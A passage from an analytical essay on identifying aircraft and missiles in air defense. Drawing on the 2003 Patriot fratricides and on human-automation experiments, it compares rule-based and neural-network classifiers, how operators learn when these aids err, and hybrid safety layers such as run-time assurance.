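The rule an engineer edits usually interacts with others. Suppose the software applies the anti-radiation rule first, and a second rule then labels any remaining silent track approaching at more than 200 meters per second a cruise missile. If an engineer narrows the first rule to speeds above 400 meters per second, the jet with the failed transponder is still misclassified, because the second rule labels it a cruise missile. An engineer who reads both rules would notice this, but might miss it if there were hundreds.

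Patriot's later software had side effects too. In its fiscal year 2016 report, DOT&E wrote that PDB-7 performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. The next version, PDB-8, was supposed to improve identification and reduce false tracks. In early tests it sent too many IFF queries, and its IFF seemed to work less well than PDB-7's. The Army changed the software again and ran two rounds of regression testing in 2017, according to DOT&E.

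These reports don't give the causes, which may have had nothing to do with the classification rules. They are still good evidence that people can fail to foresee the effects of changing software written by hand. Rules have some advantage over a learned network, because engineers can search for every rule that uses a given threshold, while retraining can change all of the network's weights at once. This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows and they interact more.

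Engineers correcting a large rule-based or learned system depend on replaying many recorded tracks through the old and new versions. DOT&E had recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and such exercises could supply these recordings. The Army had not fully acted on that recommendation by the end of fiscal year 2017.

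## What operators come to believe about each kind of aid

Until engineers correct a classifier, the main protection against its errors is a crew that recognizes them. The classifier puts a label on a screen, and an operator has to decide whether to act on it. That decision depends on the operator's mental model, a working belief about how the classifier assigns labels and when it errs. Supporters of written rules expect operators to form better mental models of rules than of neural networks, because people can read rules.

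### What it takes to overrule an aid

Suppose the invented rule for anti-radiation missiles labels a track "missile". An operator who wants to overrule it needs to know that the rule uses speed, heading, descent and IFF, and where it errs, for example on friendly jets flying home with failed transponders. The operator also needs some sign that this track is one of those jets, such as its position on a published return route.

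An operator who reads the rule learns which cues it uses, but not how friendly jets fly, how often their transponders fail, or who is supposed to be in the air tonight. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an aid's decision boundary from its error boundary. If h(x) is the label an aid gives to a track with measurements x, and y is the true class, the decision boundary shows where h(x) changes, and the error boundary separates the tracks on which h(x) = y from those on which h(x) ≠ y. A written rule gives only h, so the operator can't work out the error boundary without also knowing how y relates to x.

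Knowing the error boundary, meaning the conditions under which a classifier tends to err, can help a crew more than a better classifier would. The classifier that mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000 produced about 41 false alarms and 8.9 real ones over 41,000 sorties, so 18 percent of its alarms were real. Suppose that 36 of the false alarms, but only 0.5 of the real ones, come from tracks on return routes. A crew that knows this and holds fire on those tracks is left with 5 false alarms and 8.4 real ones. With no change to the software, 63 percent of the remaining alarms are real.

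### What Patriot crews believed

Patriot's criteria were readable in principle, but its crews didn't have this kind of knowledge. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate the shootdowns. Hawley, who led the work, says Vane was worried by the operators' "lack of vigilance", their "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and their "absolute trust in automation".

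Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. The team concluded that the crews had shown automation bias, relying on the machine more than its performance justified. The crews believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with ballistic or anti-radiation missiles, and their training did not cover the tests that had shown otherwise.

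This case study examined two incidents whose outcomes were already known, and it had no comparison group of crews who had received the test results. It therefore can't show how much better crews would have done with those results. It also doesn't test operators who have studied a rule set, because engineers could read the criteria but nobody had taught them to the crews. It does show that a system can run on readable rules for two decades and still leave its operators with a false belief about its most dangerous error.

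In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) argues that people must perceive a machine's actions as predictable, transparent and traceable to trust it. Patriot's crews trusted their system without these conditions being met. Montgomery may be right about what justified trust requires, but people will also trust a machine because their commanders tell them to and it has usually worked.

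The way crews trained made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticized "rote drills", and Hawley borrows the term "experiosclerosis" for crews' belief that they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines. Crews who know only the drills become brittle in the same sense as the software. Hawley wanted training to build mental models instead of habits. In a later account, Hawley says operators often need a deep understanding of how control algorithms determine what a system does, and should practice on "tough cases".

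Operators also need to know what the system will do next. The director who gave the "launchers to ready" order before the F/A-18 shootdown apparently wasn't thinking of the batteries' automatic mode. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested a related problem in teams of one person and two AI agents. Joint performance fell when the agents' models of each other were incompatible.

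Even a correct mental model doesn't help if the operator isn't paying attention when it is needed. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. According to Armed Forces Journal, it replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. Operators still need the knowledge to make that decision well. To provide it, Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course around deliberate practice and tried it with soldiers from an operational unit. The results were positive, and units were able to buy more training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most. The Army also tended to reassign soldiers before they had spent the several years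 in the job needed to become competent.

Meanwhile the system grew harder to understand, and readable rules don't help much if there are too many for a crew to learn. The Army Evaluation Center judged that operating PDB-6, the first major software version after the war, required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

### Seeing inside a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments on what happens when people can see how an aid works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated what New York apartments had sold for with the help of a simple formula fitted to past sales.

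The team randomly assigned the first experiment's 1,250 participants to five groups of about 250. One group had no aid. The other four had a formula with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and could see either its weights and predicted price or only the price. All participants saw the same apartments. Wherever the team compared the four groups with an aid directly, those groups also got the same predictions, so any difference between them came from how the team presented the aid.

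Participants practiced on ten apartments with feedback about the true prices, then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the aid would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, it predicted far too high a price.

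People who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. On the apartment with three bathrooms, participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who couldn't, even though they had the information needed to work out that the formula overvalued bathrooms.

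A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave nearly the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people are so busy with the weights that they don't notice when an apartment is unusual. Their later experiments support this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the aid's, those who could see the weights corrected the aid's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that an apartment had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

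People shown the eight-input formula with visible weights found it harder to predict, followed it less closely, and made larger errors of their own than people in the other three groups. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result appeared in both of the first two experiments. A real air-defense rule set probably resembles the eight-input formula more than the two-input one.

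The participants were members of the public with no time pressure and no lives at stake, and the experiments tested large errors with just two apartments, always shown last. A trained crew might do better, though it would also have less time to look at the weights. The experiments still cast serious doubt on the claim that operators will catch a rule's mistakes because they can read the rule. They also suggest an easy improvement to the display. Showing "this track is on a return route" might help more than listing the conditions the track has met.

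*From Use to Oversight* reports similar evidence from an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions. Some participants received a description of how the assistant worked, and others a description of what it did. Those who learned how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. The sample is small, and the task and stakes are very different from those in air defense, but understanding the mechanism seems to have made people more comfortable with the aid without making them better at checking it.

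### Errors that people can learn

Bansal and colleagues studied whether people could learn an error boundary from experience, leaving out the mechanism. Participants played a game in which objects of different shapes, colors and sizes passed along an assembly line. An aid called Marvin labeled each object as defective or not. The player could accept the label or press a button to get the right answer, and then saw the result.

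Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 80 percent. The program decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so players couldn't learn to spot defects and could score well only by learning when Marvin erred.

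In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realized that color didn't matter. This player made most of their wrong decisions before about the 45th object. On average, players came closer to the best strategy as the game went on.

The pattern of errors affected how well they did. Scores were higher when Marvin erred on one combination of two features than when it erred on either of two such combinations. Scores also tended to fall as the number of visible features grew. One reason is that there are more patterns to rule out. With n features that each take two values, the number of possible two-feature combinations is

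4 · n(n − 1)/2,

which is 12 for three features and 112 for eight.

Players had more difficulty when Marvin's errors were random. They still improved over time when Marvin erred on 70 or 85 percent of objects in its weak area and never outside it. When it erred on 85 percent of objects inside the area and 15 percent outside, players' correct choices stayed close to 50 percent. The payoffs may partly explain this difficulty. Outside the weak area, accepting Marvin's answer earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never erred there, so even a player who understood the pattern had little to gain by accepting.

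The team hired only 25 online workers for each version and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn, so learning was perhaps slower than it appears.

The result about randomness matters for air defense because errors that aren't random can seem random to an operator. A neural network always gives the same label to the same radar image, but the operator sees a symbol, a speed and an altitude, and two tracks that look identical on the screen may come from very different images. Bansal and colleagues call this representation mismatch. Rules that use only the speed, heading and altitude on the screen don't have this problem, which is a good argument for them.

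The argument fails when the crew cannot see what caused the error, however simple the rule is. If interference caused the error before the F/A-18 shootdown, the crew would have seen missiles appear for no visible reason.

A network can also have a fairly simple error boundary, as Shaya's networks did when the viewing angle moved away from the angles in the library. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that developers test the aid on subgroups of cases and tell users how it performs on each. For a radar classifier, this description might fit on a card, but it would need new measurements for each type of change and could cover only tested conditions.

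Learning by experience also requires feedback. Marvin's players found out immediately whether they were right, dozens of times in one sitting. A Patriot crew may go weeks without seeing a real missile, and if it correctly holds fire on a mislabelled jet, it may never find out what the jet was. Exercises and recorded engagements are probably the only places where a crew could see enough errors to learn a pattern.

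### When an update makes the team worse

A crew that has learned an aid's weaknesses can lose that knowledge overnight when engineers install a new version. In related work, Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate update can lower the performance of the person and the aid together if it makes mistakes on cases where the person had learned to trust it. They call an update backward compatible if it keeps getting right what the old version got right, and measure this as

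compatibility = share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

Suppose an old classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 tracks, all of them jets in steep dives. The crew knows this, checks diving jets carefully, and catches 45 of the mistakes, so five get through. The new version mislabels only 30 tracks, but 20 of them are jets flying level, which the crew has no reason to doubt. If the crew catches nine of the other ten and none of the 20, then 21 mistakes get through. Accuracy has risen from 95 to 97 percent, but the crew acts on about four times as many wrong labels. Compatibility, the share of tracks the old version labeled correctly that the new one also labels correctly, is still high at 930 out of 950, or about 98 percent.

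Engineers can reduce this problem by penalizing new errors during training, or by choosing the most compatible of several versions with similar accuracy. They can also warn the crew. This is easier with a short rule, because the engineers know exactly which tracks will change label. For a retrained network, they can only report the differences that appeared in tests.

Even with written rules, some Patriot updates were not easy to explain. PDB-7 did better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others, so a crew would have needed to know which threats fell into each group and unlearn some of what it knew about the old version.

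### Explanations and trust

Operators who see an aid make mistakes may stop using it even when it performs better than they do. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with advice from an automated aid. They initially assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err.

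Explaining why the aid erred restored trust and made people rely on it more, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. Such an explanation can make mistakes seem understandable, and therefore acceptable, without helping anyone spot the next one. Readable rules make these explanations easy to give, so they may not produce the sensible trust that some people hope for.

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes a similar test with 91 students and 226 slides, in which the aid was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The students relied on the aid when they shouldn't have (misuse, 0.27) more often than they ignored it when they shouldn't have (disuse, 0.13), regardless of how reliable it was.

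These rates don't mean that misuse does more damage. If 0.27 is the share of the aid's wrong answers that people accepted, and 0.13 the share of its right answers that they rejected, the number of mistakes depends on how good the aid is:

| Aid's accuracy | Mistakes from misuse | Mistakes from disuse | Total | Total if people always follow the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 26 | 33 | 23 |
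| 60% | 24 | 18 | 42 | 90 |

People would have made fewer mistakes if they had followed the better aid blindly. With the worse one, their own judgment would have prevented more than half of its errors. This calculation simplifies by applying the same average rates to both aids. Telling operators to "question the system more" could therefore help or hurt, depending on the system. Hawley makes the same point about mass missile attacks, which might overwhelm a crew that trusts the automation too little.

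Professional experience doesn't necessarily protect people from following an aid when it is wrong. Labroots (2025) reports on an Ohio State University study in which nurses decided correctly when an algorithm was correct but tended to make wrong decisions when it was wrong.

### Reliability and confidence on the display

Operators might rely on an aid more sensibly if they know how often it is right. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) examines the disclosure of an aid's reliability. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), from a Canadian defense research project on how soldiers tell friend from foe, summarizes three experiments on trust in such systems. Users' trust didn't necessarily match the system's reliability, but it guided how they used the system.

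The third experiment varied the display. Users' sensitivity, which in such studies usually means how well they tell targets apart, increased when a graphical element on the screen visibly degraded as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the main display included the reliability information than when it appeared separately. Bryant concludes that interface design matters for trust. The finding applies equally to rule-based and neural aids, as long as someone knows how reliable the aid is.

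A single reliability figure can mislead operators if one of an aid's two answers is more trustworthy than the other. For example, a crew told that its IFF is "95 percent reliable" cannot tell from that figure how much stronger a valid reply is as evidence than silence.

Many learned classifiers can also display a confidence for each case. Spain (2009) had 115 participants search for hidden enemy targets in simulated SAR images with the help of an imperfect aid. The aid was described as either an expert or a novice, and it displayed a confidence of 75, 50 or 25 percent. Both the description and the displayed confidence influenced how much people trusted the aid and followed its advice. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that 41 participants in a similar task were more willing to comply with a highly confident "expert"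 aid.

It is good that people respond to a system's stated confidence if the figure is right. But they would presumably also have believed the overconfident Air Force program, or a classifier whose confidence nobody had corrected for the base rate. A corrected display might read "about 1 in 50 alerts like this is real". A crew could grasp that quickly, but it would still be wrong if conditions had changed in other ways.

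A rule has no confidence to display, but engineers could show how narrowly a track met each condition, for example "descent 6°, threshold 5°". This display would be accurate and easy to check, though the apartment experiments are a reason to test it before assuming that more detail helps. A saliency map over a radar image would need even more testing.

### After repeated false alarms

A crew that sees repeated false alarms will probably begin to act on fewer alarms. This "cry wolf" response helps only if the crew can tell which alarms to ignore.

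Take the 41 false alarms and 8.9 real ones again, with the invented self-defense costs of 2 lives for each friend shot down and 10 for each missile missed. Here is how different responses compare:

| What the crew does | Friends shot down | Missiles missed | Expected cost in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every alarm | 41 | 0 | 82 |
| Fires on half of them at random | 20.5 | 4.5 | 86 |
| Never fires | 0 | 8.9 | 89 |
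| Holds fire only on return routes | 5 | 0.5 | 15 |

The table leaves out the missiles that the classifier occasionally fails to flag, since they add the same loss to every row. Among crews that can't tell true alarms from false ones, general distrust only moves the result along a line between always firing and never firing. The crew that knows where the false alarms come from does far better than any of those crews.

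People may nonetheless drift into general distrust. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalized more broadly from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. A crew that watches a network mistake a paraglider for a drone might therefore start to doubt the network's missile warnings, which could be good. Whether people generalize as broadly from an error by a written rule is a separate question, though rules are hardly more flexible than networks.

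Crews can also trust a system too much after a long run of correct labels. Hawley proposes the same remedy for too much trust and too little, which is for crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they need to scrutinize it more closely. This is close to learning an error boundary, and it requires examples of both successes and failures.

Commanders may also want different habits at different times. Montgomery describes a Navy that trains people in peacetime to put human judgment above the machine's, but expects them to trust the machine with their lives in war. In Montgomery's fictional example, a destroyer's crew has set its defenses to require human permission and has less than five seconds to respond to incoming missiles. Even operators who know exactly when their aid errs couldn't use that knowledge in so little time.

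### The comparison that would settle more

None of these experiments compares a rule-based aid with a neural network of equal accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared visible and hidden versions of the same fitted formula, and Bansal and colleagues varied an imaginary aid's pattern of errors. Each study isolates one important difference, but an actual network would differ from a rule in both visibility and errors, and operators might also hold different beliefs about "AI" and "software".

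*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examined how bias in an aid's errors affects people's trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. Similar studies could be done with air-defense crews relatively easily.

A direct test would start with a rule-based classifier and a neural network built for the same recorded tracks. Engineers would adjust both to the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate, since two aids with equal overall accuracy could still make very different mistakes. Each trained air-defense operator would then work with one of the two aids. Half of the operators in each group would know only their aid's error rates. The other half would also receive the best available briefing, which would include the rule's conditions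 or a description of where the network errs.

Partway through, the experimenters would change the conditions without warning, for instance by making friendly transponders fail more often. In one set of trials, they would choose tracks on which the two aids remained equally accurate, so that any difference came from the operators. In another, they would let each aid's accuracy fall as far as it would in reality. They would record how many wrong labels and how many right ones the operators overruled, and how long it took.

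A smaller additional test could separate the effect of an aid's errors on trust from the effect of its reputation. Some operators would see the network's labels but be told they came from written rules, and others would see the rules' labels but be told they came from the network. If trust followed the description instead of the labels, the problem would lie in what people expect of AI.

The experiment wouldn't need thousands of people. Suppose operators overrule 70 percent of one aid's errors and 50 percent of the other's. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

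n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.7·0.3 + 0.5·0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

independent decisions about wrong labels. One operator's decisions resemble one another, so they aren't independent. If each operator faces six wrong labels and the correlation between any two of those decisions is 0.2, the requirement doubles to 180 decisions, or 30 operators per group and 120 for the four groups.

Realistic error rates make operator trust slow to study. If an aid errs once in 1,000 tracks, an operator has to judge 6,000 tracks to encounter six errors, which takes 50 hours at 30 seconds each. Raising the rate to one in 20 would cut this to an hour, but an operator who sees an error every ten minutes is unlikely to develop the kind of trust that Patriot's crews had. A few crews would therefore have to complete the 50-hour version.

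## Designs that combine rules and learned classifiers

Engineers can add software to catch some of the classifier errors that operators miss. In the simplest design, a neural network proposes a label and a written rule blocks it in certain cases. For example, the rule might block the label "missile" for any track that has a valid IFF reply or is slower than every known missile. The rule then ensures that the network can't get a friendly aircraft shot down once the battery has received the aircraft's reply, even if nobody has verified the network.

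### What a written limit adds

Suppose the system calls a track a missile only if the network and the rule agree. Let a_N and a_R be the shares of friendly flights that the network and the rule would each label a missile, and m_N and m_R the shares of missiles that each would miss. Then

combined false-positive rate ≤ min(a_N, a_R),

combined miss rate ≤ m_N + m_R.

How much the rule helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the network. The invented rule for anti-radiation missiles mislabelled one returning jet in 444. If it is paired with a network that mislabels one in 1,000, and their errors are independent, the pair raises about 0.09 false alarms in 41,000 flights. If the rule also mislabels every jet that the network does, the pair raises 41, as many as the network would alone. Both would rely on flight profile and IFF, so the true figure would probably be much closer to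 41. A rule helps more if it uses something the network doesn't receive, such as a map of return corridors.

Limits based on physics block only impossible labels, so they don't prevent errors that are physically plausible. For example, a speed or altitude limit loose enough to admit every anti-radiation missile that Patriot's criteria covered would also have admitted the Tornado.

### Run-time assurance

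Control engineers call the general pattern run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which can be a person or an unverified network, and a monitor that switches to a simple backup when the system gets close to danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats run-time assurance as a complement to testing and verification, which can't anticipate everything a system will encounter.

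The US Air Force's F-16s have such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The software rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. A car that brakes at a meters per second squared and is d meters from a wall is safe only if its speed v satisfies

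v ≤ √(2·a·d).

With a = 8 and d = 25, the limit is 20 meters per second. A car traveling at 30 meters per second hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision.

This pattern suits air defense poorly. A car can stop and an F-16 can pull up, but a Patriot crew that doesn't know whether a track is a missile or a friendly aircraft has no action that is safe in both cases. A written limit can guarantee that the battery never fires automatically at a track inside a return corridor, but that track could still be a missile.

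Even a safe fallback can intervene unnecessarily. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, made a learned driving program miss an obstacle in a simulator by replaying commands it had given on an empty road. The car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer, but never crashed when a laser-based detector triggered the brakes. When the obstacle stood harmlessly in the next lane, however, an older version of the safety layer let the car finish only one run in ten. A newer version, which also used the program's own lane detection, let it finish seven. The detector's guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what kind of object it is, which an air-defense classifier has to determine.

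### When the limit gets bad data

The guarantee in the driving study also requires working sensors. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails if the monitor uses the output of a component that the learned detector also depends on. If that component and the detector are both faulty, the chance of a wrong action rises from zero to f₁·f₃, where f₁ is the probability that the detector's fault leads to a wrong action and f₃ is the probability that the shared component's fault spreads to the monitor.

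In air defense, the track itself is a shared input, so a false track would mislead the network and the limits together.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend "reasonableness checks" on incoming data. Auto GCAS must not act if a subsystem it needs has failed, because with faulty navigation data it could roll upside down and pull into the ground. An air-defense system could stop treating a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile whenever its own IFF is incomplete. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes loaded, and its computer could have checked for them. That check might have changed the label, though it would not have detected the fault in the Tornado's transponder.

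The limits also have to be acceptable to crews. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and one pilot thought a single false pull-up would make pilots switch the system off. Crews would presumably also switch off a limit that often blocked real missile warnings.

### Withholding a label when classifiers disagree

Engineers can also let a system give a vaguer answer when its evidence conflicts. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) do this with flight tracks in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*. They simulated 500 tracks, each 20 seconds long, for each of eight target types, including missiles, fighters, bombers and airliners. Two neural networks and a support vector machine, an older kind of learned classifier, labelled each second of flight using the target's motion and how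 strongly it reflects radar.

The team combined the answers with Dempster-Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a group of classes as well as to a single class. In a simplified example, one classifier assigns 0.9 to "bomber" and 0.1 to "airliner", while another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The combined weight is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "bomber" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "airliner". The remaining 0.74 is conflict. The standard rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so "bomber" gets 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 percent. The team's rule moves the 0.74 to "bomber or airliner", which becomes the answer.

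This method labelled 88 percent of the one-second pieces correctly, compared with 74 to 81 percent for the single classifiers and 85 percent for the standard rule. But the answer "bomber or airliner" counted as correct for either aircraft, so some of the gain may come from vaguer answers. Air-defense crews especially need to tell those two aircraft apart.

After labelling a target's type, the system uses written rules about its course and a decision tree to classify it as hostile, suspicious or non-hostile. A vague type label can lead to a more threatening classification. Under the team's definitions, an airliner heading toward the observer is "suspicious", but a target labelled "bomber or airliner" on the same course can be "hostile".

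Checking for conflict between classifiers also cannot reveal an error they share. Suppose each second of a friendly jet's flight looks slightly more like a missile's, so the system assigns a belief of 0.6 to missile and 0.4 to jet. If it treats the observations from ten seconds as independent, the odds become (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it reports a missile with 98 percent confidence. The Tornado's flight profile and silence could have led classifiers to agree consistently on the wrong answer in this way.

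Bhutia and colleagues tested their method with added noise, but not with new target types or new behavior. Accuracy fell from 87.5 to 82.1 percent when the noise was 0.5 times the typical spread of the measurements, and to 72.6 percent at 0.7 times. The training and test tracks came from the same simulator, which limited airliners to speeds of 75 to 105 meters per second. Real airliners cruise at more than twice that speed, so an ordinary flight would fall outside the test conditions. Bhutia and colleagues also acknowledge that the method handles only one target at a time and doesn't model deception.

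### Tracking filters with learned corrections

The range-profile classifiers that received an aspect angle from a Kalman filter combined physics with learning. Lee, Ahmed and Russell (2026), in *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification*, use the filter itself as the classifier. They train one filter for each type of drone. Each filter assumes that the drone keeps a constant velocity, and a small network corrects that assumption and the filter's uncertainty estimate.

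To classify a track, the system checks which filter predicts the next position best. Suppose filter A misses by 10 centimeters and filter B by 20, and both expected errors with a standard deviation of 10. In one dimension, the odds shift toward A by a factor of

e^((2² − 1²)/2) ≈ 4.5.

The system combines such factors over 10 to 40 seconds, and softens them because the filters are never exactly right.

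The team tested the filters on simulated flights of two drones and indoor recordings of three, adding 10 centimeters of artificial noise to the recorded positions. It compared them with an ordinary fitted Kalman filter for tracking, random forests (groups of decision trees) for classification, and recurrent neural networks for both. On the recordings, the best hybrid had an average position error of 8.3 centimeters, compared with 8.8 for the ordinary filter and 8.7 for the network. It also had the highest median classification accuracy, while the random forests did little better than guessing. In simulation, the hybrid did better than the network with few training flights and worse with many.

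Physical structure also made the filter's estimates of its own errors more accurate. Squared errors on the recordings were about 2.6 times the filter's estimate when the network could adjust the motion and the uncertainty separately, and about 1.1 times when equations of motion tied the two together. Lee and colleagues prove for a simpler, unchanging filter that position measurements alone can't determine an unrestricted uncertainty, however much data there is. This is a good reason to include physics, especially when an air force has only a few recordings of a new drone.

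The test flights were separate from the training flights, but the team didn't deliberately change the conditions. A new drone would get the label of whichever filter fitted it best, even if none fitted well. Engineers could add an "unknown" label for tracks that no filter predicts well, but a new missile that flew like a known jet would pass that check.

### Learned models that people can read

An algorithm can also learn the rules themselves. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should do this instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

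Rudin also argues that a model can be readable without losing accuracy. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or speed, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For instance, US courts predict whether people will be arrested again using COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs. A learned list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

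Interpreting a model can also help people improve it. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on fixed data, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly.

An air-defense example shows why. Suppose that in training exercises every friendly aircraft answered its IFF query and no missile did. An algorithm could then learn this list:

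1. If the track gave a valid reply, label it "not a missile".
2. Otherwise, label it "missile".

The list correctly classifies every training example and every held-back example from the same exercises. An officer who read it would immediately ask about broken transponders, but a network could learn the same thing without anyone noticing. The officer would also see that the list ignores whether the enemy's aircraft are flying, so the crew has to consider that separately.

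Recent evidence mostly supports Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested a readable model that adds up a learned curve for each input. On health-survey data, the readable model scored 0.843, while boosted trees, a neural network and a large pre-trained model scored 0.843 to 0.844. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, and the pre-trained model took about 19 minutes.

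*TabTune* (2025) reports that pre-trained models for tabular data are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested, so using the standard ones may reduce accuracy somewhat.

Choosing a readable model isn't simple either. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for classification. They also tested the methods under changed class proportions, but only up to a factor of two. Going from a balanced training set to Iraqi airspace in 2003 would cut the share of missiles by a factor of more than 2,000.

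Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, where interpretability is harder to define, but thinks engineers can build some interpretability into the models. A person could read a list of rules about individual pixels without understanding what they mean. The same is true of rules about the slices of a range profile, which can brighten or fade when the target turns slightly. Learned rules therefore suit the flight data behind Patriot's 2003 labels much better than they suit radar signatures. Even with flight data, the thresholds are learned from examples and can be wrong in a new war.

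### One track through a combined system

A battery could combine these ideas. Several learned classifiers would label each track every second, and the system would withhold the label if they disagreed. Written rules would then change "missile" to "unknown" if the track was inside a return corridor or had given a valid IFF reply. The battery would not be able to fire automatically at an unknown track.

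A friendly jet with a dead transponder approaches at 260 meters per second, descending at 6°. The classifiers all label it "missile", so they don't conflict. The speed and transponder rules don't block the label either, because a missile could fly at that speed and the jet sends no reply. But the jet is inside a return corridor, so the corridor rule changes the label to "unknown" and the crew has to decide. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, so a rule like this might have saved it.

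It would have worked only if the battery had the corridor's location. The real battery lacked even its Mode 1 codes, so it might have lacked the corridor too. These are the likely results for that jet and two other tracks:

| Track | Learned classifiers | Written limits | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent jet, corridor loaded | missile | corridor limit applies | unknown |
| Silent jet, corridor not loaded | missile | none applies | missile |
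| Real missile inside the corridor | missile | corridor limit applies | unknown |
| False missile track caused by interference | missile | none applies | missile |

The benefit in the first row comes with the drawback in the third, since the crew loses time when the missile is real. The crew may also still fire at an "unknown" track, as the crew of the USS Gettysburg did.

If Postol's explanation of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the false track stayed directly behind a real aircraft as seen from the radar. Engineers could add a rule that marks any missile track as "unknown" if it does this for several seconds, but someone would have had to anticipate such false tracks before the war. Without that rule, the false track would pass every check, and a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as its launchers were ready.
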